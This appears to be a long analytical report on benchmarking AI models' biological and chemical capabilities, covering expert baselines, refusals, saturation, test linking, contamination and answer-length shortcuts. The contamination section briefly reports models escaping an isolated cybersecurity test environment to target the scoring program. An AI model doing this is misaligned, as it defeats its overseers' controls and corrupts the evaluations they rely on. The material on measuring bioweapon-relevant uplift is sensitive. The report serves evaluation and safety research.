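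SecureBio has three other written tests, all without images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on a few pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying. World Class Bio uses free-form answers, and the grader checks each against lists of points it must and must not contain.

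In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on molecular biology, 64.7% on human pathogens and 53.2% on World Class Bio. In June, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 60% on molecular biology and 68% on World Class Bio. Sol set new records on both tests and on VCT, but not on the human pathogens test. It outscored every human expert on all four.

GPT-5.5 scored higher on pathogens than on routine laboratory methods, but the two tests have different questions, and the pathogen questions may be easier for models. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is more capable on pathogens. Only comparisons between models on the same test are meaningful.

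Even those comparisons can be difficult because some models decline many of the questions. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered in both the molecular biology test and the pathogen test. However, SecureBio found that Opus 4 had refused more than half of the molecular biology questions and more than 90% of the pathogen questions. A score based on so few answers is a poor guide to how the model would do on the whole test, especially if it declined the harder questions.

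Scores on World Class Bio have changed least regularly from model to model. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it answered, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%, all higher than the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored higher than all of them. The test has only 96 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 points, and some of these differences could come from the choice of questions.

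SecureBio gives two figures for GPT-5.5, 53.2% and about 59%, and the unexplained gap between them adds to the uncertainty. Refusals can't account for all of it, because GPT-5.5 declined 4.9% of the questions, and leaving those out would raise its score from 53.2% to at most 56%.

SecureBio's live dashboard shows Bio Capabilities Index values for more than three years of models from nine companies. Its commentary in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a clear rise across model generations but gives no yearly rate like the one Epoch AI gives for general ability. The index is therefore good evidence that capability is rising, but the separate tests provide more information about how much.

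Progress has been less even on agentic tests. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on a set of computer-based biology tasks, which included writing code for a laboratory robot, but it did not beat the best earlier models on any of them. Its biological reasoning was strong, but it sometimes made simple mistakes with its software tools, such as submitting a program with faulty indentation.

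In another test, the model has to rebuild a published AI biology tool from the paper that describes it. SecureBio reports that the versions GPT-5.6 Sol built recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, which matched or modestly exceeded every other model SecureBio tested.

### Protocols and biological design

OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's results on three biology tests of practical laboratory knowledge besides VCT. It compares each score with a different expert reference, as the table shows.

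| Test | Questions | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% (80th percentile, rounded) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% (80th percentile) |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% (most common expert answer) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

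Surprisingly, Astra scores far above strong virologists on VCT but below strong scientists on ProtocolQA, which asks about published protocols, even when every refusal is counted as a success. OpenAI describes the errors in ProtocolQA as egregious, which may make them fairly easy for an experienced scientist to spot. People and models may also have different relative strengths. Either way, the result counts against any general claim that models now troubleshoot laboratory work better than experts.

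The result doesn't directly contradict AISI's finding that every frontier model it tests beats experts at troubleshooting. AISI compares models with the average expert, while OpenAI sets a higher bar, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists. The sample of 108 questions also gives a margin of error of about ±9 points, so Astra's refusal-adjusted score of 45.4% is only just compatible with a true score of 54%.

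TroubleshootingBench is a useful check on ProtocolQA because its protocols aren't available online. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and made up three realistic failures for each. Astra beat the expert reference without any adjustment for refusals. However, OpenAI set that reference at the 80th percentile of only 12 scientists' scores, so two or three people's scores largely determine it.

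The score on the tacit knowledge test is much harder to interpret because it could be anywhere between 63.3% and 90.0%, depending on how Astra would have answered the questions it declined. OpenAI says the adjusted score is similar to those of earlier models, so the test provides no evidence of recent progress. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and TroubleshootingBench because they may now be too easy for models.

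OpenAI also tests biological design by having models predict experimental results. One test, from the company Dyno Therapeutics, concerns variants of a virus shell that scientists use to deliver genes. The model gets 5,000 variants with their measured performance and must rank 1,100 others. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for an ordering unrelated to the true one. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529. Both beat a simple method based on an open protein model, which scored 0.288, but fell short of OpenAI's reference level of 0.600.

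In a test on SHP2, a well-studied human protein, the model receives measurements for about half of 411 single mutations and predicts the rest. The score is R², the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain. Sol scored 0.30 and Astra scored 0.40, still below OpenAI's reference level of 0.60. On a test of how viruses interact with host cells, Sol's best result was 0.43 and Astra's was 0.45, against a reference level of 0.75.

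Sol and Astra came out only about ten weeks apart, so this series is too short to establish a trend. It does show that a new model can improve at one biological skill without improving at another. OpenAI says its reference levels for the newer design tests are preliminary and were difficult to set, so comparing the two models with each other is more informative than comparing them with those levels.

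### How far open-weight models trail

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from such models and that the developer can't fix the problem afterwards. The date an open-weight model reaches a given score therefore matters separately from the date the first company's model reaches it.

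AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by four to eight months in general ability. The four-month figure comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages. The eight-month figure, which AISI treats as an upper limit, is based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The two estimates may differ because trailing developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter, or because open-weight models are weaker at long tasks. Neither estimate uses biology tests, so the lag in biology could be different.

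The most direct evidence in biology comes from Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for 13 open-weight models on the 200-question Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 59.0%, and Beam came eighth with 48.5%. The lowest score was 43.2%, still well above the median expert's score of less than 33% on questions in their own field.

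Kimi K3's score falls between SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so the best open-weight models performed roughly as well on this test as the closed models of spring 2026. With 200 questions, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about ±7 points, which is too wide to rank these models reliably. Reflection also counted refusals as wrong answers, which could only lower the open-weight models' scores.

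This near-tie may not extend to riskier subjects, because the molecular biology questions concern routine methods, which textbooks and online discussions cover much more fully than work with unusual viruses. *Beam Model Technical Report* also cautions that the scores don't show whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's results. Still, routine methods are a large part of any biology project, and open-weight models now answer questions about them better than most specialists do.

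### Chemistry

AISI's chemistry set is about as large as its biology set. Experts averaged 48% on it, higher than their average in biology. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models as far above PhD-level expertise in biology, with chemistry "fast catching up". At the end of 2025, models' lead over experts was therefore smaller in chemistry but growing quickly.

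At least part of the difference comes from chemistry's higher baseline, which makes the same raw score a smaller relative lead. Models' raw scores could be similar in both subjects.

In troubleshooting, by contrast, experts scored higher in biology (44%) than in chemistry (38%). A model with the same raw score in both subjects would therefore have a larger lead over experts in chemistry. AISI's figure of almost 90% applies to the biology questions, not to chemistry.

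WMDP is the other repeated measure. In Amazon's reports on its Nova models from 2025 and 2026, three models scored 63%, 66% and 71% on WMDP's chemistry questions, and in one comparison other models scored up to 76.5%. If a model can answer some questions without guessing and guesses the rest, a score of 63% means it can answer about 51% without guessing, and a score of 76.5% means it can answer about 69%.

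The lowest and highest Nova scores differ by eight points. The margin of error on that difference is about ±6.4 points, even without a question-by-question comparison, so chance in the choice of questions would not usually produce a gap this large. The differences of three and five points between neighbouring scores are within the margin. These results are consistent with gradual improvement, but they come from a single company's models and a test of factual knowledge.

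WMDP also has less support as a safety test in chemistry than in biology, because Li and colleagues compared only its biology questions with questions too sensitive to publish.

Tests cover chemistry much less than biology. All four of SecureBio's written tests are in biology, as are all ten tests that OpenAI describes under biological and chemical capabilities for GPT-6 Astra. WMDP has about three times as many biology questions as chemistry questions.

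Biology takes priority over chemistry mainly because biological threats could do more harm. OpenAI gives this reason for its own priorities, and it uses its biology results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. SecureBio points out that biological agents, unlike toxic chemicals, can reproduce, so an infection can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it.

This is a sensible way to divide limited testing effort, but it doesn't justify treating a biology score as a measure of chemistry ability. The substitution works only if models improve in both subjects together, and AISI found that their lead over experts differed between the two. A model unusually strong in chemistry could be released without any of OpenAI's tests detecting that strength. Reflection treats the two subjects separately, giving biological and chemical weapons their own risk ratings in *Beam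 Model Technical Report*.

### Comparing results from different evaluators

AISI and SecureBio use different questions, scoring rules and kinds of experts, but both found that the best models scored above the average expert by 2025 and were still improving. This agreement is stronger evidence than either series alone, because an unusual set of questions or a weak group of experts would be unlikely to affect both in the same way.

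The two tests agree much less on the size of the lead. On AISI's relative scale, GPT-5.5's VCT score would be about +1.35, more than twice the +0.6 that the best models reached on AISI's biology questions. GPT-5.5 is newer than any model in AISI's series, but even o3's VCT score from April 2025 would be about +1.0. Much of the difference probably comes from VCT's all-or-nothing scoring, which keeps the experts' average very low.

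"Better than experts" also means something different in each series. AISI compares models with the average expert, SecureBio often reports the share of experts that a model outscores, and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of experts on some tests and the most common expert answer on another. On VCT, changing from the average virologist to the 80th percentile raises the score a model must beat from 22.1% to 31%. Outsiders also can't check whether the same models lead in AISI's tests and on VCT, because AISI doesn't name the models in its charts.

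Developers' reports leave out many details needed for comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks several reports against STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long answers. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. The paper also found that developers sometimes report the same benchmark, such as VCT, in different ways.

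Even a single company's figures can change over time. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. The trend may therefore depend on whether each model's score comes from its own launch report or all the scores come from the latest report.

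## What a trend loses when a test reaches its ceiling

Even a perfectly consistent series of scores can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones once the test runs out of difficult questions and the best models all score near the top. Evaluators call this saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks on many subjects and found high or very high saturation in 29.

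### Why few questions still separate the models

A question helps compare two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this happens mostly on questions whose difficulty is close to the best models' ability. All the leading models get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. As models improve, more of a fixed test becomes easy for all of them, so fewer questions can distinguish between them.

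For example, the leading models might all get the same 340 questions right on a 400-question test and the same 20 wrong, which leaves 40 questions to separate them. If model A gets 24 of those right and model B gets 18, A scores 60% on the 40 questions and B scores 45%. Their overall scores are 91.0% and 89.5%, so the 15-point gap appears as only 1.5 points on the chart. The 1.5-point gap is also hard to distinguish from noise. If A alone is right on 11 questions and B alone on 5, the margin of error is about ±2.0 points, even with a question-by-question comparison.

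Some of the 20 questions that every model fails may have the wrong answer in the key. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge scores 95%. A model could score higher only by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by having seen the key. Akhtar and colleagues point to a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where OpenAI found that automatic checks rejected working solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed.

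Nobody knows where VCT's ceiling is. Ho and Berg note that its questions are specialised enough to reach the limits of expert consensus, but they consider an error rate of 50% implausible because other experts reviewed the questions so thoroughly. The ceiling is therefore probably well above the 55.8% that GPT-6 Astra scored in September 2026, though it could be well below 100%.

### What a flat line can mean

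Scores can level off because models have stopped improving or because they have reached the test's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when scores can't distinguish the leading models, whether those scores are high or low, and saturation when the scores are also near the ceiling. If the best five models all score about 40%, a later model may still score clearly higher. Stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart because evaluators rarely have good estimates of a test's noise or its ceiling.

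To compare benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error. They call the result R and define a saturation index as exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n.

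That choice greatly affects the index for tests the size of VCT. If the best model scored 56% on 322 questions and the fifth-best scored 48%, the index would be about 0.79, which they class as high saturation. Calculating it with all 322 questions would lower it to about 0.02, which they class as low. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't show that models can still improve on a test with a top score of 56%. When they repeated the analysis with full test sizes, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking hardly changed. Their findings about which tests saturate are therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

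Larger tests were less saturated. Older tests tended to be more saturated, but the trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence about the many private tests in biology.

When a trend flattens, the best way to interpret it is to give the same models a harder test. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scores rose by only about two points on VCT but by at least nine on World Class Bio. Someone who saw only the VCT results might have concluded that the models had nearly stopped improving at biology.

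### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

In June 2025, Ho and Berg published a review of biological testing for Epoch AI. They read the latest model reports from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and counted a test as a benchmark if it had closed-ended questions and automatic grading.

The shares Ho and Berg found are based on very small counts. Benchmarks made up four of the ten tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (40%), two of the four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (50%), and four of the five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). The shares also depend on how the tests are counted. Ho and Berg treated the four parts of LAB-Bench as one test, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to seven of 13 (54%). They could not calculate a share for the other five companies because Meta mentioned little beyond red-teaming and, as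 far as Ho and Berg could find, the other four had not said whether they tested for biological risk.

To look for saturation, Ho and Berg gathered published scores from several sources and plotted them against expert baselines. Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023. By mid-2025, the best models clearly outscored the experts and were close to full marks on most of the tests. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP to be largely saturated, but not VCT, where the best score was o3's 43.8%.

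Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described VCT as saturated because the model beat the expert baseline. Ho and Berg are right that this was a mistake. Virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT, so a model can double their score and still get most of the questions wrong, which leaves room for the test to measure progress long after models overtake the experts.

VCT scores still haven't reached the ceiling. The best is Astra's 55.8%, up 12 points since the review. But the percentile version of the series has already reached its limit, because two models score higher than every virologist. Scores on other biology tests are closer to the ceiling. In a December talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) described many of these tests as "pretty much saturated".

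Changing a saturated test's format can sometimes give scores room to rise again. Ho and Berg considered ProtocolQA, one of the LAB-Bench tests, largely saturated, but Astra scored only 41.4% on OpenAI's open-ended version. Changing the format isn't a dependable solution, though, since Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between open-ended and closed-ended benchmarks.

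### Whether a full rule-out test is still evidence

Many of these benchmarks are useful mainly for ruling out danger. Once every leading model passes, harmless and dangerous models get the same result, so the test can't rule out danger for any of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, for example, it said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk the way it had for every earlier model. A low score can still rule out danger in a small model, but safety policies mostly concern the strongest models.

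Passing many such tests is arguably still some evidence of danger. In the made-up example from the first section, one pass raised the chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to 58%. If a model passed five tests like this, and the results were independent among dangerous models and among safe ones, the chance would rise to 82%. Real results are not independent, because a model good at written biology will probably pass all five whether or not it could help someone build a weapon. If the five tests always gave the same result, the chance would stay at 58%. For several multiple-choice tests of similar knowledge, the right figure is probably closer to 58% than to 82%.

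A pass is more informative when the test covers something sceptics believed models lacked. Some sceptics argue that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, which models can't easily learn from text. Ho and Berg say that high scores on tests of tacit knowledge should make those sceptics somewhat more concerned. In SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, departing AI director Seth Donoughe goes further, arguing that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words.

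Even when models pass many written tests, a person with excellent advice may still lack the manual skill or well-equipped laboratory needed to use it, and the tests measure neither. The first models to pass provided new information, but once everyone expects the next model to pass, its result adds little.

Ho and Berg conclude that the tests made biological danger plausible without providing strong evidence of it, and that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards as a precaution. This is reasonable, since the tests can no longer provide evidence that a model is safe. Developers need different tests to learn much more.

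### Harder questions

The obvious replacement for a test that has reached its ceiling is a harder one of the same kind. One example is SecureBio's World Class Bio, on which human experts score below 15%. SecureBio is also preparing VCT-2, a successor to VCT.

Harder tests may not last long either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio, which leaves at most 32 points of possible improvement. The test's wide margins of error will also make it hard to tell the leading models apart as their scores converge.

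Esposito and Zhang argue that replacement tests become increasingly expensive. As AI models improve, fewer people can write a question that challenges them, and fewer still can check the answer. In their economic model, the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. They assume this rather than prove it, but it is plausible for subjects in which only a few people know the answer. They also expect private companies to spend too little on good benchmarks, because much of the benefit goes to governments and others who don't pay for them.

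At some point, no expert will be able to write the answer key. SecureBio suggests using tasks that people can't do but can check, such as predicting the result of an unpublished experiment, where the laboratory provides the answer. The biological design tests that OpenAI gave Astra already work similarly, with measured results as the key. This approach doesn't suit a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear.

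### Tests of doing the work

Agentic tests resemble the help a user might want more closely than written questions do. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three agentic tasks that combine biology with programming, with ten runs per task. Each task corresponds to a step on a possible path to harm.

The expert baseline came from biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology work and at least two years of Python programming. The experts had up to five hours for each task and couldn't use AI. They spent 175 hours on the tasks in total, and each task's baseline came from between nine and 13 people. Their average scores, with partial credit, were 33%, 22% and 20%.

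Liu and colleagues report that all the models they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but this applies only to models that attempted the tasks. On the most sensitive task, three of the eight models refused every time and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time. The other four scored between 39% and 78%.

The experts' scores probably understate what they could do in their normal work. The tasks required them to write code for jobs they might usually do by hand or with dedicated design software, and some of their submissions contained programming errors. The models' lead therefore partly reflects their skill at programming. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest letting experts use their own tools in future.

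Liu and colleagues also tested one of the tasks in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a robot to join pieces of DNA with a standard commercial kit. A person set up the equipment and passed error messages back to the model until the instructions ran. All three experiments produced the correct DNA, which is good evidence that success on this task can carry over to real equipment. The result provides little evidence about the other two tasks, since the laboratory work covered only a routine procedure. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* concludes that models make some technical steps more accessible but can't yet automate the whole path.

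ABC-Bench is already partly saturated. Two models got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs, and a third got a perfect score on another task, counting only the attempts it didn't refuse. Models have the most room to improve on the task with no published method to follow. An agentic test can therefore still saturate if the work it covers is well documented.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, presented in 2025, tests a different skill, the use of specialised biological AI tools to design proteins. In the first results, three of the six models refused every task and the other three performed inconsistently. When SecureBio gave ABLE to the pre-release GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model refused so often that there were few results to analyse. Scores on ABLE may have a long way to rise, but the refusals make it difficult to tell. SecureBio reserves the test for independent assessments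 and doesn't release it openly.

These tests also cover only part of what an agent might do. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier agentic tests either measure knowledge alone or limit tool use to side tasks, so they don't measure a model's ability to improve a biological design over repeated attempts. The paper introduces a rival benchmark, which is a reason to stress these gaps, but Liu and colleagues also describe ABC-Bench as far from comprehensive.

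### Linking an old test to a new one

Every replacement test starts a new series of scores. Evaluators need to give both the old and new tests to some of the same models to connect the two series.

In this made-up example, models B and C take both tests, while A takes only the old one and D only the new one. The log-odds columns use the logistic model from earlier.

| Model | Old test | New test | Log-odds, old test | Log-odds, new test |
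|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | – | 0.85 | – |
| B | 85% | 20% | 1.73 | −1.39 |
| C | 94% | 40% | 2.75 | −0.41 |
| D | – | 65% | – | 0.62 |

The gap between B and C is 1.02 on the old test and 0.98 on the new one, so a unit of log-odds means about the same on both. The tests differ mainly in difficulty. B's log-odds are 3.12 lower on the new test and C's are 3.16 lower, an average of 3.14. Adding 3.14 to D's 0.62 gives 3.76 on the old scale, or a score of about 98% on the old test.

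The linked series now runs 0.85, 1.73, 2.75 and 3.76. The steps are 0.89, 1.02 and 1.01, so progress was roughly steady. On the old test alone, the scores would have been 70%, 85%, 94% and 98%, and the shrinking gains would have looked like a slowdown.

If B were the only shared model, an evaluator could work out how much harder the new test was, but would have to assume that the two scales had the same units. With no shared models, nobody could tell whether D's 65% was better or worse than A's 70%. Evaluators therefore need to run a new test on older models while developers still offer those models. They can also include some old questions in the new test, although those questions have had more time to leak.

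The link is least reliable when the shared models score near the top of the old test. If the old test's answer key were wrong on 4% of questions, the real ceiling would be 96%, and C's 94% would be almost a perfect score. Correcting for this raises the gap between B and C on the old test from 1.02 to 1.81. The gap on the new test is still 0.98, so each unit on the new test now equals about 1.84 units on the old scale. The three steps become 1.05, 1.81 and 1.89, so progress now appears to accelerate after B, even though the scores are the same.

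Scores near the bottom of a new test also cause problems. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The best time to link two tests is while several models score in the middle of both, which means introducing the new test before models reach the ceiling of the old one.

SecureBio is in a good position to do this because it already tests every model under identical settings, and one purpose of its public dashboard is to detect saturation. Its Bio Capabilities Index also links many tests, so one faulty test should distort the result less than in the example.

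Even a well-made link depends on both tests measuring the same skill, which is more plausible for VCT and VCT-2 than for VCT and ABC-Bench. GPT-5.5 set a record on VCT but not on any ABC-Bench task. The results of a link between VCT and ABC-Bench would depend on which models the evaluator used to make it.

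## Leaked questions, shortcuts and refusals

A score can be misleading even when it is well below the test's maximum. A model will score higher than its knowledge justifies if it has seen the questions before or can pick the right option without knowing the subject, and lower if it refuses to answer some questions. On a rule-out test, an inflated score leads at worst to unnecessary safeguards, but a score that is too low can make a dangerous model look harmless.

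### What leaked questions do to a score

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the benchmark. A model with web search may also find the answers online while taking the test.

Suppose a model knows 60% of the material, and a fifth of the questions have leaked into its training data. It gets every leaked question right, which is worth 20 points, and 60% of the rest, which is worth 48 points. It therefore scores 68%. More generally, if K is the share of the material the model knows and L is the share of questions that leaked, then

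score = L + (1 − L)K,

so the leak adds L(1 − K) to the score. The same leak would add 14 points for a model that knows 30% of the material, but only 2 points for one that knows 90%. A leak that reaches every model equally therefore narrows the gaps between them. In a trend, though, older models often finished training before the test came out and get no benefit. A newer model that knows exactly as much as an older one could then appear eight points better.

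The example assumes that the model has memorized every leaked question and that these questions are as hard as the rest. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy questions leak more often, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and share them less widely. If so, the inflation would be smaller, since the model would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly without the leak.

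An evaluator who knew how many questions had leaked could reverse the calculation. Outsiders rarely know this, because they can't search the training data of most leading models. Even a developer who searches its own data can miss reworded copies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on rephrased test questions raised a small model's scores to GPT-4's level. Filters that match strings of words missed the rephrased questions.

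### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types according to which defences fail against each.

| Type | What reaches the model | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | Keep the questions private and remove copies from training data |
| Derivative | The material the question was based on | Track sources, and write questions that combine several of them |
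| Temporal | The result the question asks the model to predict | Ask about results unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Change the names and numbers and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolate the test and review what the model did |

A private test set protects only against direct contamination. Even if ProtocolQA's questions had all been kept private, a model that had read the original published protocol might notice the changed step from memory. This should be less of a problem for VCT, whose writers drew on their own laboratory experience, and for TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols aren't available online.

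Temporal contamination matters most for tests of biological design. A model asked to predict measurements that were published before its training ended may recall them instead. Distributional contamination is the hardest kind to separate from real ability, because people also learn by practicing a type of problem. Angulo and colleagues suggest that evaluators decide in advance on changes that shouldn't affect difficulty, such as renaming things, and report scores with and without those changes.

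Acquired contamination depends on the particular test run, so a benchmark's makers can't guarantee its absence. The model may find the answer in a file left in the test environment or on a web page. In rare cases, a model may escape an isolated environment, as OpenAI models did in July 2026 when they broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation found that they were targeting the scoring program. Angulo and colleagues treat this as evidence that isolation can fail, but not of how often it does. Most written biology tests carry much less of this risk, because the model needs no tools to answer them.

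The five types help in deciding what to check, but different readers may not apply them in the same way. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports and record what each document disclosed about eight items, including the five types. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across 29 documents, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 for the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded some documents a second time, kappa between the two rounds was 0.84.

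Some of these low values matter less because the coders usually agreed. They gave the same code for derivative contamination on 79% of documents, but kappa was zero because almost no document mentioned it. Two people who each marked 90% of documents "absent" at random would agree 82% of the time. The disagreement about acquired contamination is more serious. The coders agreed on only 55% of documents, and many of their disputes were about whether the category applied at all.

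None of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five types of contamination, and only 5% fully reported their controls on direct contamination. For most published scores, readers therefore can't tell which types the evaluators ruled out.

### When looking up the answer is part of the danger

Anthropic ran into two of these problems when it tested Claude Opus 4 on computational tasks that involved analyzing and engineering pathogens. According to the model's system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, some of the tests had "a small amount of data leakage". Anthropic had meant the tasks to measure skill with software tools and long chains of reasoning, but models could get very high scores by searching the literature or recalling what they had read in training.

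The scores were therefore poor evidence of those skills. However, Anthropic concluded overall that Claude Opus 4 was still far from being able to speed up work in computational biology. Leakage doesn't undermine that conclusion, because it could only have made the model look more capable.

Angulo and colleagues define contamination relative to the ability a score is supposed to show, so whether leakage matters also depends on what the test is for. A person seeking help with a published method benefits just as much from a recalled answer as from a reasoned one, so finding the answer in the literature is part of the capability being tested. Recall doesn't help with a problem if nobody has published a solution, and a high score based on recall would then exaggerate the danger.

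The virologists who took VCT could use the internet, so letting a model use it too makes the comparison fairer, provided the answer key isn't online. Blocking known copies of the test would leave the rest of the scientific literature available.

### Canary strings, held-out questions and private tests

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. The method works only if developers do the search, and it fails when someone copies a question without the string, for example into a forum post.

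Held-out questions are ones that a test's makers keep private when they publish the rest. If a model does much better on the public questions than on similar held-out ones, the public set has probably leaked. This comparison needs many questions. If a model scores 68% on 1,273 public questions and 60% on 122 held-out ones (the sizes of Li and colleagues' public and private biology sets), the margin of error on the gap is about ±9 points, so even the eight-point effect in the first example could be chance.

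Another option is to keep replacing the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites LiveBench, which limits contamination by drawing on recent sources. But each replacement changes the test, so tracking a trend requires a way to link the old and new questions.

Many biology evaluators keep the whole test private so that models aren't trained on it. AISI does this, and also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Secrecy doesn't fully protect a test, because evaluators usually have to send the questions to a developer's servers to test a model, and they depend on the developer not to keep them for training.

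When a test is secret, outsiders also can't look for wrong answers in the key, judge whether the questions measure what the evaluator claims, or repeat the test on another model. Angulo and colleagues propose a standard form on which evaluators would disclose how they controlled contamination, but acknowledge that outsiders couldn't verify what evaluators wrote.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping test questions in a protected pool, publishing how evaluators write, review and score them, and making governance independent. They argue that publishing the questions makes a test less valid over time, but that openness about procedures makes it easier to trust. This approach suits biology well, because some of the questions would be unsafe to publish anyway. Independent reviewers would still need access to the questions, since a good procedure can produce a faulty test.

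### Picking the right option without the question

A multiple-choice question can give away its answer. Writers often make the correct option longer than the others because they add qualifications to make it strictly true. A model can learn such patterns from other tests and pick the right option without any knowledge of the subject, which evaluators call a shortcut.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They were training small models on data without hazardous biology text, and they needed to know whether those models lacked the knowledge.

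Three other models received only the four answer options for each WMDP question and scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their correct answers had been unrelated, that number would have been only about 179, so the options for some questions clearly helped all three models in the same way. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, since the best of the three models, Llama 3.3, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out.

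O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, nearly a third of the set, leaving 868. The table shows the effect on their model trained on unfiltered data and on one trained on filtered data.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Removing the questions that O'Brien and colleagues considered exploitable through shortcuts lowered the first model's score by almost 10 points. Its lead over random guessing fell from about 28 points to 18, so roughly a third of its apparent knowledge came from those questions.

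Some of that third probably reflected real knowledge, however. In some of the removed questions, one option is a true statement about biology and the others are false, so a model that knows the subject can pick the true one without seeing the question. In support of this explanation, the filtered model scored 16.5 points lower than the unfiltered model on the shortcut questions, which would be surprising if they tested only the ability to spot clues in the wording. The remaining 868 questions are therefore harder as well as less open to guessing tricks, so the 10-point drop overstates the effect of those tricks.

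O'Brien and colleagues also used a format that prevents a model from comparing options. They showed it the question with one answer at a time, measured the probability it assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. They excluded 197 questions that make sense only with all the options visible. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, which suggests that their small lead over chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions came at least partly from comparing options.

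The possible distortion on WMDP is smaller for the strongest models. A model that scores 86% on the full set gets about 1,095 questions right. Even if those include all 405 shortcut questions, it must get about 690 of the other 868 right, or 79%. Shortcuts can't explain high scores on WMDP, but they raise weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, which makes progress look slower than it was. A cut-off for ruling out danger is also harder to interpret when a simple rule based on length scores 46%.

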